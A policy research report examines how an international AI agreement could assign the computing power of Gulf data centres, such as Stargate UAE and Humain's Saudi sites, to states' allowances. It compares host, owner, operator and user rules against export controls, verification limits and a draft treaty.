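# Whose Allowance Counts AI Data Centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia? Assigning Gulf Compute to States in an International AI Agreement

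## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The UAE–US AI Campus is a complex of data centres under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE and US governments announced it in May 2025, with 5 gigawatts planned on a 10-square-mile site. Its first phase is a 1-gigawatt installation named Stargate UAE. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. According to the partners' launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 will build Stargate UAE and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a research group's directory of large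 AI sites, lists OpenAI as the user of the chips and G42 as their "likely" owner. The UAE, G42, Oracle and OpenAI could therefore each claim, with some justification, to have this campus.

An international agreement could give every state an allowance, meaning an amount of computing power that the state may have or use. Whose allowance would the Abu Dhabi campus then use up? The agreement would need an attribution rule to decide which state's allowance a given chip or computation counts against. The rule could assign the chips to the state where they are located, or to the home state of the company that owns, runs or rents them. No such agreement exists, and in April 2026 international proposals to govern computing power were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

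Assigning a single Gulf data-centre campus to one state rather than another could shift a large amount of computing power. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, finished the first two buildings in December 2026. They will provide 200 megawatts and are now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI expects those 200 megawatts to hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and projects 2.02 million for the full gigawatt in early 2028. That would exceed all the computing power OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

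### Chips, clusters and why anyone would limit them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple arithmetic operations at once. Training or running a large AI model consists mostly of these operations. Some AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and others are custom designs, such as Google's TPUs. Developers connect thousands of chips with fast links so they can work on the same job, and a group connected this way is called a cluster. The data centre is the building or buildings that supply the cluster with electricity and cooling.

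What counts as one data centre is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single AI data centre if they are near each other (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. By that definition, the Abu Dhabi project may become several data centres. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials began revising the plan after Iranian missiles and drones hit Gulf states in 2026, and that everything beyond the first phase will probably go to other sites around the country. The split would matter under an agreement that counted "facilities" or exempted small ones, but not under one that counted chips.

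Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is a misleading measure of computing power. Epoch AI instead converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. By this method, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Electrical power is a worse measure because the computing power per megawatt varies. Epoch AI projects about 1,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first phase in Abu Dhabi and about 2,020 for the finished cluster, presumably because later buildings will hold newer chips. An allowance in megawatts would therefore let a state increase its computing power without using more of its allowance.

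*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the usual reasons for limiting computing power rather than data, algorithms or the abilities of finished models. The most advanced AI systems cannot do without computing power, and engineers can measure it. Outsiders can detect it because it takes up space and draws electricity. A government can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Few companies supply computing power, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

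A known weakness of this choice is that a fixed allowance permits more capable models over time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about six times less training computation to reach the same capability. If that pace held, after two years a fixed allowance would be enough to train a model that needs 36 times as much computation today. Negotiators would have to keep revising the allowances, whichever state they assign the computation to.

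### The building, the chips and four roles

From here on, "owner" means the owner of the chips in a data centre, although in everyday speech it means the owner of the building. The building hardly matters for an allowance because it cannot compute anything without chips, and whoever owns it may not own the chips inside. For example, Khazna has completed two buildings in Abu Dhabi, but this does not show who owns the chips that go into them.

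| Role | Definition | At Stargate UAE | State charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | The state on whose territory the chips stand | UAE | UAE |
| Owner | The company or state with legal title to the chips | G42, "likely", according to Epoch AI | UAE, if G42 holds title |
| Operator | The company that runs the machines day to day and controls who can log in | OpenAI and Oracle, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae | United States |
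| User | The company or state that rents the computing power and decides what to run on it | OpenAI, according to Epoch AI | United States |

The four roles yield only two candidate states here, but which state fills which role is uncertain. Epoch AI describes the ownership only as "likely", and the same entry notes that reported export agreements suggest "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Who holds title depends on the Gulf contracts. If Oracle does, an owner rule would count the chips against the United States' allowance, and only a host rule would count them against the UAE's.

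*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, defines an operator more widely than the table does. It counts any company that either ran the site's operations or provided cloud services there, which can include both a company that looks after power, cooling and repairs and another that holds the passwords. The company with the passwords matters more for a limit on computing because it can shut a customer out.

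The term "user" also needs a boundary. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that the platform would let every UAE government agency connect its data to the most advanced AI models. An agency that sends questions to an OpenAI model is OpenAI's customer. OpenAI is still the user, because it rents the chips and decides which models they run. The line is not perfectly sharp, since every question sets off some computation, but a rule based on customers would have to assign individual queries to states.

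The owner and the user of AI hardware are often different companies, and not just in the Gulf. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google's AI laboratory, by contrast, belongs to a company that owns a very large number of chips. An owner rule and a user rule would therefore identify the same company for much of Google's computing, but different companies for nearly all of OpenAI's.

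### Chips held and computation spent

Koopmanschap and Barten note that the threshold in an AI agreement can limit either capacity or use. A capacity limit caps the chips a state may have. Its natural unit is FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. H100-equivalents also measure computing speed, as does total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, on which one H100 scores about 15,824. A use limit caps the computation a state may perform, and its unit is FLOP.

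Epoch AI's figures for Abu Dhabi can be used to convert H100-equivalents into operations. The finished cluster would perform 4 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the opening phase's 253,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸ in a year if they ran continuously at full speed, which no real cluster does.

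*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on use. Its draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The two finished buildings could reach the banned level in about 33 minutes at theoretical peak, or a little over an hour at the 50% utilisation assumed in the draft's cost estimates. These ceilings apply to single training runs, so the runs do not count against any national total. The draft also forbids groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. This rule restricts capacity in order to enforce the limits on use. Something like it seems unavoidable, because nobody can check what a chip is computing without knowing where the chip is.

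The user matters much more under a limit on use than under a limit on capacity. A capacity limit treats a chip the same way whether it is training a model, answering questions or standing idle. The facts behind a host or owner rule change only when somebody moves or sells the chip, while its tenant can change in an afternoon. Suppose OpenAI rented the whole opening phase from January to June and an Emirati university rented it from July to December. A capacity limit with a host rule would count 253,000 H100-equivalents against the UAE all year. A use limit with a user rule would count each tenant's computation against that tenant's country, at most 0.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for each half-year, and nothing for days when the machines stood idle. A capacity limit with a user rule would be awkward, because the chips would have to be reassigned from the US allowance to the UAE's on 1 July.

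If an agreement limits the use of compute, negotiators could still count every FLOP performed in the UAE against the UAE's allowance, whoever the user is. The UAE would then be answerable for decisions that OpenAI makes in California.

### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on a standard restatement of American foreign relations law, describe two grounds for it that bear on data centres. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Governments invoke territory more often for data centres, but the United States and China also rely on nationality in laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it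 is stored.

Both principles apply in Abu Dhabi. The UAE may regulate the campus because it is in the UAE, and it has a second basis for regulating G42, which is an Emirati company. The United States may regulate what Oracle and OpenAI do there because both are American. Neither state's claim overrides the other's, so the law of jurisdiction alone cannot determine whose allowance the chips should count against. A host rule assigns the chips by territory, and the other three rules assign them by nationality.

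Nationality is also easier to rearrange than location. Chips are in one country at a time, but a company can act through a subsidiary registered almost anywhere. If Oracle ran its part of the site through an Emirati subsidiary, an agreement would need a rule for whether that subsidiary counted as Emirati or took the nationality of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

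A government can have a legal claim over a data centre without being able to control it. Richardson and colleagues stress that a government's ability to restrict a data centre's use depends on its enforcement power, the cooperation of companies and existing international agreements. The UAE could presumably send officials into the building or cut off its electricity. The US government could order OpenAI to abandon a training run or Oracle to close an account, but it could hardly put inspectors in the building without Emirati consent.

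### Four tests for a rule

A good attribution rule should count every chip, count none of them twice by accident, rest on facts that a verifier can check, and charge a state that has the power to stop the activity. (The verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether an international body or another party to the agreement.)

Every rule except the host rule can leave chips uncounted even when nobody cheats. If a chip's owner or operator comes from a state outside the agreement, there is no allowance to charge it to. A chip between tenants has no user whose state could be charged. The owner may also be unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies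 and unknown owners. The host rule, too, fails to count a chip if nobody knows where it is.

Double counting means counting the same chips in full against two states' allowances when the agreement is meant to count them once. It happens when states use different rules. If the UAE declared every chip on its soil while the United States declared every chip that American companies operate, the opening phase in Abu Dhabi would appear in the world total as 506,000 H100-equivalents, twice its actual size. Using one rule everywhere removes most of the risk, but companies from different states can share the same role. OpenAI and Oracle are both American, so an operator rule gives the same result whichever of them is in charge. If G42, an Emirati company, shared the work, the agreement would need a way to divide the chips. Negotiators might also deliberately count the chips in full against both states,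 to give each a reason to monitor them, and could set the allowances to match.

Verifiers can check where chips are and who owns them more easily than who is using them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers that verifiers can establish, now or in the near future, how much computing power there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and running models. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi is 20 times that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry of chips, their owners and their locations that every sale would update. Rentals would not update it, so it would not show who was using the chips. To identify the user, a verifier would need the operator's customer records or some measurement of the work itself. The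 UN board also warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks based on where the hardware is.

An allowance means little unless the state it is assigned to can stop the activity that counts against it. If OpenAI started a training run from California in a UAE data centre, a host rule would count the run against the UAE's allowance. The UAE could end the run by cutting the power, but that would also stop every other job in the building. A user rule would count the run against the United States' allowance. The United States could order OpenAI to stop, but might need the operator or the host to confirm that the run had ended. Controlling access to the computing power is more precise than cutting the electricity, and the two governments intend to share some of that control in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling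 of Phase 1* (2025) states that the campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and that both governments have committed to stricter checks on who the customers are.

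## Who owns, runs and rents the Gulf campuses

Most of the public evidence about the Gulf campuses comes from press releases, US export rules and news reports. These usually make clear who is constructing the buildings and which American company will be involved. They are much vaguer about who legally owns the chips, which is the fact an owner rule depends on.

### Stargate UAE: buildings and operators

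Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* identifies Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, as the site's developer. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Khazna therefore probably owns the buildings, but it is not wholly Emirati-owned. DatacenterDynamics reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-linked fund, and Silver Lake, an American investment firm, took minority stakes in Khazna in April 2025.

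The first two buildings have now reached commissioning, the stage at which engineers test power, cooling and networks before customers move in. On 18 November Epoch AI still put the site's current computing power at zero. Its forecast that both buildings would be running by 1 December relied on satellite images from November 2025 and on the progress of a similar Khazna building in the emirate of Ajman. The figure of 253,000 H100-equivalents is therefore an estimate of what the buildings will hold, and nobody has published a count of chips delivered.

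A separate estimate points to the same size. The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. The two estimates match if one GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, which is close to the ratio of their 8-bit speeds.

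The launch statement does not specify how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the operator's work. A week earlier, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said only that American companies would operate the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services" in the region, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Oracle's chairman described the project as a pairing of Oracle's cloud with the UAE's infrastructure, mohamedbinzayed.ae reports, which suggests that Oracle will run the machines and rent them to OpenAI. But *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes Stargate as OpenAI's own infrastructure platform, and OpenAI may well control some of the access itself, which would make it both operator and user. An inspector would need to know how the two companies split the work, because only the company that controls the logins has the records of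 who logged in.

### Who holds title to the chips

The launch statement names Nvidia as the supplier of the GB300 systems, but neither it nor OpenAI's announcement names a buyer. Epoch AI describes G42 as the "likely" owner. This is the most specific public attribution among the sources here, but it is a researcher's judgement rather than a record of ownership.

G42 might own the chips, since it leads the project, funds the construction and was due to receive chips of its own under the deal between the two governments. But Oracle might own them instead, as it was expected to at Stargate's first American site, in Abilene, Texas. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy the Nvidia chips there and lease the computing power to OpenAI. If the partners copied that arrangement in Abu Dhabi, Oracle would own the chips and G42 would be its landlord. G42 and Oracle could also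 each own some of the racks, in which case an owner rule would divide the chips in a single building between two states.

The export arrangements provide some indirect evidence. Under the framework the two governments agreed in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. G42 was to get about 20%, the newspaper reported in July 2025, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the IEEE ComSoc page. The rest would go to American companies operating in the UAE. G42's share would be about 100,000 chips a year, the same number that Epoch AI says "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire. That is also roughly the number of GB300s needed to fill the first two buildings, so G42 could have supplied the whole opening phase from one year's share if Washington had let it have that share.

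By July 2025 the US Commerce Department no longer planned to approve Nvidia chips for G42, although officials left open the possibility of doing so later. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. If G42 had no other licence, it could have owned at most some 89,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the chips in the opening phase, and someone else would have had to own the rest. In July 2026 the US government stopped requiring licences for G42's chips, so the licence figures cannot be used to determine who owns the chips being installed now.

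### From licences to a list of approved companies

The licences for companies like G42 were contentious when the US government granted them, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. G42 responded by designing its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment. In a statement reposted by AI Spectrum India, the company describes it as a framework approved under Commerce Department guidelines that governs how G42 deploys the chips. A verifier checking where G42's chips were and who was using them would probably start with that system's records, which G42 itself keeps.

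The change in July 2026 came through a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency within the Commerce Department. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned corporations and contractors;
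- G42 and its cloud company, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days.

US approval of an American company extends to its subsidiaries, so an Oracle subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi gets the same treatment as Oracle in Texas. For this purpose, the US government has gone by the parent company rather than the place of registration.

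The exemption applies only if the "ultimate consignee" (roughly, the party abroad that receives the goods) and all the end users are on the list of approved companies, but the purchaser need not be. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at the firm Skadden, therefore advises exporters to check the consignee and every end user rather than just the buyer. A bank or leasing company could buy chips for Stargate UAE and keep title to them while G42 received them and OpenAI used them. An inspector would not learn from the list that this owner existed.

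The authorisation for G42 and Core42 also expires, on 6 April 2027, and one way of keeping it would change the result under an owner rule. (Egan and colleagues give 10 April, but the Federal Register has 6 April.) The two companies must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, a phrase BIS does not define in the rule. It could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling a majority of the shares to Americans, and these would affect Emirati control quite differently. In July 2026 G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an Emirati newspaper's account of a Wall Street Journal report.

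Suppose G42 does hold title to the first 253,000 H100-equivalents and reincorporates in Delaware next March. An owner rule based on place of registration would move all of them from the UAE's allowance to the US allowance, even though the chips had not moved and Sheikh Tahnoun might still control the company. A rule based on control would leave them with the UAE if he did. The July rule gives G42 a commercial reason to make a change like this even though no allowances exist.

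A further US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts chip exports according to who will use the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or 0.3% of the planned opening phase in Abu Dhabi. The requirement applies worldwide and covers later transfers within a country, including those that accompany a change of customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

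The same rule formally removed most of the January 2025 regulation that would have allotted chips by country. American policy towards the UAE now relies mainly on named recipients and customers' nationality. Gulf operators that want American chips must therefore identify their large customers' ultimate parents, which is most of the information a user rule would need.

### Microsoft in the UAE

Microsoft already runs AI chips in the UAE in its own cloud. The company said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. Licences granted in September 2025 covered the equivalent of another 60,400. The total of 81,900 comes to about 26,000 H100-equivalents by the TPP measure (an A100 scores 4,992), or a tenth of Stargate UAE's opening phase. This comparison is rough because Microsoft may have used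 a different conversion.

Microsoft obtained the licences and runs the cloud service, so it presumably both owns and operates the chips. If so, they would count against the United States under either an owner rule or an operator rule. The users are harder to identify. Microsoft said that it uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as well as its own, but only its customer records would show how much of the capacity serves those models and how much other companies rent as servers for their own work.

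Microsoft and G42 announced in November 2025 that Khazna would provide another 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, with the first of it due before the end of 2026. The buildings belong to G42's side. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* names Microsoft as the main tenant of Khazna's 100-megawatt Ajman building, but it is a commercial project listing and a weaker source than a statement from either company. Nagraj reports that Khazna was about to deliver the Ajman site in December 2026. The Ajman building may be part of the 200 megawatts or additional to them.

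Microsoft also owns a minority stake in G42, which it acquired along with a board seat for $1.5 billion in 2024. If an agreement divided a company's chips among its shareholders' home states, Microsoft's stake would make some of G42's chips count against the United States. Assigning them all to the controlling shareholder's home state would avoid dividing them, provided it was clear who had control.

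The Abu Dhabi campus is meant to have other tenants besides Stargate UAE. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A register of chips that listed the campus as a single entry would soon have to list each building separately, and perhaps each hall.

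### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Humain is the Saudi counterpart of G42, with a more direct link to the state. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia would sell Humain 18,000 GB300 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 46,000 H100s. A sale to Humain is better evidence of chip ownership than anything in the Stargate UAE announcements, although Humain could still resell the chips or pass them to a joint venture.

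For its larger sites Humain announced three partnerships in November 2025, each with a different structure.

The biggest is a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Humain and xAI described it as a joint development with xAI as the first customer, which makes xAI the user, at least at first. "Joint development" could mean that xAI helps to design a building that Humain owns, or that the two companies share the chips, the operation or both.

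Humain and Amazon plan an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with up to 150,000 AI accelerators, some made by Nvidia and some by Amazon. Amazon normally owns and runs the hardware in its cloud regions, and it would be unusual for it to sell its Trainium chips. An owner rule might therefore count the Trainium chips against the United States and the Nvidia chips in the same hall against Saudi Arabia.

The third partnership is a joint venture with AMD and Cisco, in which the two American companies would hold minority stakes. It is to start with 100 megawatts, all of it for Luma AI, an American developer of video models. If the venture itself buys the chips, assigning them by majority shareholder, which is Saudi, would count them all against Saudi Arabia's allowance, while assigning them by shares would split them between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

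All of these are plans that the companies announced in 2025, and the megawatts are targets. Humain's licence of that November, for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, would cover only a fraction of the planned capacity. The July 2026 exemption is for the UAE alone. Saudi Arabia has long been in Country Group D:4, one of the groups of destinations for which BIS enforces its licence requirement for advanced chips. This difference affects evidence as well as supply, because an applicant for an individual licence must identify the parties to a shipment to a government before the chips leave. Under a standing exemption, the exporter checks the list and keeps the records itself.

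### Emirati money in American data centres

Under the US-UAE deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in exchange for chips, The Straits Times reports. For every dollar it puts into Stargate UAE and the wider campus, it is to put another into American AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). A source told Axios that the investments, made through G42, could total $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion going to each country. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, described the commitment in terms of capacity. He said the UAE would fund American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own, IEEE ComSoc reports.

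The two descriptions could lead to different amounts of computing power, because a dollar buys different amounts of capacity in Texas and Abu Dhabi. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion and Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, so an outlay of $8 billion to $10 billion in the Gulf would cover at most a third of the first gigawatt. Other investors, lenders or tenants would have to pay for the rest. If the tenants pay for the chips, they probably own them.

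A host rule would count all the chips the UAE finances in the United States against the American allowance. Under an owner rule, the count would depend on the form of the investment. MGX was an investor in the American Stargate project by May 2025, but a shareholder in a company does not own the company's chips. If the UAE held only a minority stake, the chips would still count as American unless the agreement assigned a company's chips to its investors. If an Emirati company bought the chips for an American site, they would count against the UAE, even though the US government could send inspectors to the building at any time.

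Gulf investors may also come to own part of the user, OpenAI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were in talks to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investment on that scale would make them significant shareholders in OpenAI but would not give them control, and its headquarters would stay in San Francisco. The investment would therefore not change the result under an operator rule or a user rule based on the location of the headquarters.

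### One campus or a network of sites

In March, the Iranian attacks that led Emirati officials to revise the 5-gigawatt plan damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Four of the six people who described the revision to Reuters in September 2026 expected the project to become a network of data centres across the UAE. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The country's mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. Even the first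 phase, which stays in Abu Dhabi, will probably get some added protection.

Moving a building from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah would not change the result under a host rule, because both are in the UAE. But it would make the chips harder to count, because an inspector could learn much less from satellite images about a hall inside a mountain than about a building in the desert. A hall for military data would also be unlikely to have the same user as Stargate UAE, and the armed forces might not let an American company operate it or a foreign inspector enter. UAE government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, so they could also own the chips in the hall. All four rules would then count it against the UAE.

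For its November 2026 threshold, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A dispersed Emirati network might well meet that description. A similar clause in an agreement would stop the UAE from getting under a per-facility threshold by spreading its computing power across several sites.

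### What the contracts would add

Press releases cover only what the partners chose to announce at the time, and phrases such as "built by" and "operated by" leave their roles unclear. The signed contracts would clarify much of this. A purchase contract would show when title to the hardware passes from Nvidia and to whom, and a services agreement would show who may admit or remove a customer.

Even the contracts would not prove to an inspector that the chips had arrived, or that they were still in the building a year later. An owner can sell its chips and lease them back, or pledge them to a lender who takes them after a default, and the original purchase contract would show neither. A tenant may also sublet its capacity. A contract that reserves a whole building for OpenAI would show that OpenAI is entitled to the computing power, but not whether it was training a model or leaving the machines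 idle at a given time.

The table lists who fills each role at each site, as far as the announcements, licences and reports support it. "Presumed" means the entry is inferred from the announced roles or from a company's usual practice, and "unknown" means the evidence here is not enough to tell who fills the role.

| Site | Building owner | Chip owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi (1 GW planned, 200 MW in commissioning) | Khazna (presumed) | G42 "likely", according to Epoch AI; Oracle possible | OpenAI and Oracle; division of work unknown | OpenAI |
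| Khazna's Ajman site (100 MW) | Khazna (presumed) | Unknown | Microsoft (presumed), if it is the tenant | Unknown |
| Microsoft's existing UAE cloud | Unknown | Microsoft (presumed) | Microsoft | Microsoft and cloud customers; shares unknown |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia (500 MW planned) | Humain (presumed) | Unknown | Unknown | xAI, as first customer |
| Humain and Amazon, Riyadh (up to 150,000 accelerators planned) | Unknown | Unknown; Amazon presumed for its own chips | Amazon (presumed) | Unknown |
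| Humain, AMD and Cisco, Saudi Arabia (100 MW planned) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Luma AI |

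## What draft AI agreements say about assigning compute

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted a full agreement of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and nearly every other state would ideally join. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

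The draft gives no state an allowance of computing power, but it still has to settle the related question of who must declare the chips in a building and who must stop a forbidden training run there. It assigns these duties mostly by "jurisdiction", which it never defines.

### "Jurisdiction" in Abu Dhabi

Under Article I, every party must prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". A state's jurisdiction presumably extends beyond its borders here, because otherwise the article would not need to mention both. Article II defines 20 terms, including "training run" and "AI chips", but not "jurisdiction", "owner", "operator" or "user".

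Article IV limits training. No party may carry out a run above the limits or "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. An entity is a company or person rather than a place. OpenAI falls within both American and Emirati jurisdiction when it works in Abu Dhabi, so both states would have to stop a forbidden run there.

Article V, on hardware, requires each party to ensure that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction is in a facility it has declared to the agreement's technical body. Location is the more natural basis for jurisdiction here, since chips have no nationality. An appendix on finding the chips supports this reading, because it calls for each country to locate the clusters "within its borders". But if Oracle owned the chips in Abu Dhabi, the US government could argue that they were within its jurisdiction too, and nothing in the text rules this out.

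Suppose OpenAI wanted to train a model in Abu Dhabi using 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for the ban but high enough to need approval. The technical body would first have to receive a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Any party with jurisdiction over OpenAI would have to submit this report, including both the UAE and the United States. The US government could obtain the code and data more easily than the UAE could.

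The UAE would also have to admit inspectors from the United States and China, and both countries' inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Chinese inspectors would then be visiting a campus that the UAE obtained partly by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China. The UAE would have little say, because the Executive Council that governs the agreement would at first consist only of the United States and China.

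Two reports on the same run would be a minor problem, since the technical body could match them. A missing report would be more serious, and it could happen because the draft does not make either government primarily responsible for reporting, so each might assume that the other had done it. Negotiators could fix this fairly easily, for example by having the host state file the report and the user's home state vouch for its contents.

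### What the register would record

The register in Article V would suit a host rule much better than the alternatives. Each party would have to list its clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update the list at least every 90 days. The list would have to give the clusters' locations, the type, quantity and serial numbers (where available) of their chips, and the links between the chips. It would not have to name the owner, operator or tenant. A verifier could therefore add up the chips in each country, but could not tell from the register whether G42 or Oracle owned the ones in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE and the United States both listed the opening phase, the verifier could spot the duplicate from the matching serial numbers.

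Parties would also have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips within a country or across a border, and wait for the technical body's approval. "Transfer" here seems to mean mainly physical movement, since the provisions cover routing, custody and receipt. Article VI separately requires the technical body to track sales, so there should be a record if G42 sold its racks to Oracle without moving them.

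A change of tenant would be easier to miss. If Oracle replaced OpenAI with another customer, no clause would require notice of the change, although a state would still have to report the new tenant's larger training runs. Under Article VII, the technical body may choose among several methods, including declarations in which a cluster's operator lists what the chips are running, but the draft does not require the operator to name its customers.

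### Limits on runs and limits on states

Article IV limits each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of a model that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. The agreement does not limit how many runs a state may host or how many chips it may hold. At 50% utilisation, the opening phase in Abu Dhabi could complete about 8,000 runs a year just below the 10²⁴ limit. If the inspectors approved them all, it would not matter whether the runs belonged to the UAE or the United States, because neither would have a national limit to exceed.

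Which state the compute is assigned to would matter a great deal under a national allowance. Suppose each state could use 10²⁷ FLOP a year for training, an illustrative figure. The Abu Dhabi site would reach that limit in about six weeks. The UAE would then have to stop all training on its territory for the rest of the year under a host rule, including by its own universities, whereas under a user rule the United States would have to stop every American developer from training anywhere in the world.

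Nationality still matters under a limit on each run. OpenAI could split a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP equally between Abu Dhabi and Texas, so that each site performed 8 × 10²³, which is below the ceiling. The run would still be illegal, because the draft defines a training run as a computational process, wherever it takes place. But an inspector who saw only the work in Abu Dhabi might think it was legal. The US government would have the best chance of learning the total, because it can inspect the Texas site and demand records from OpenAI. If "jurisdiction" meant territory alone, the UAE would be responsible for half a run and might not know about the other half.

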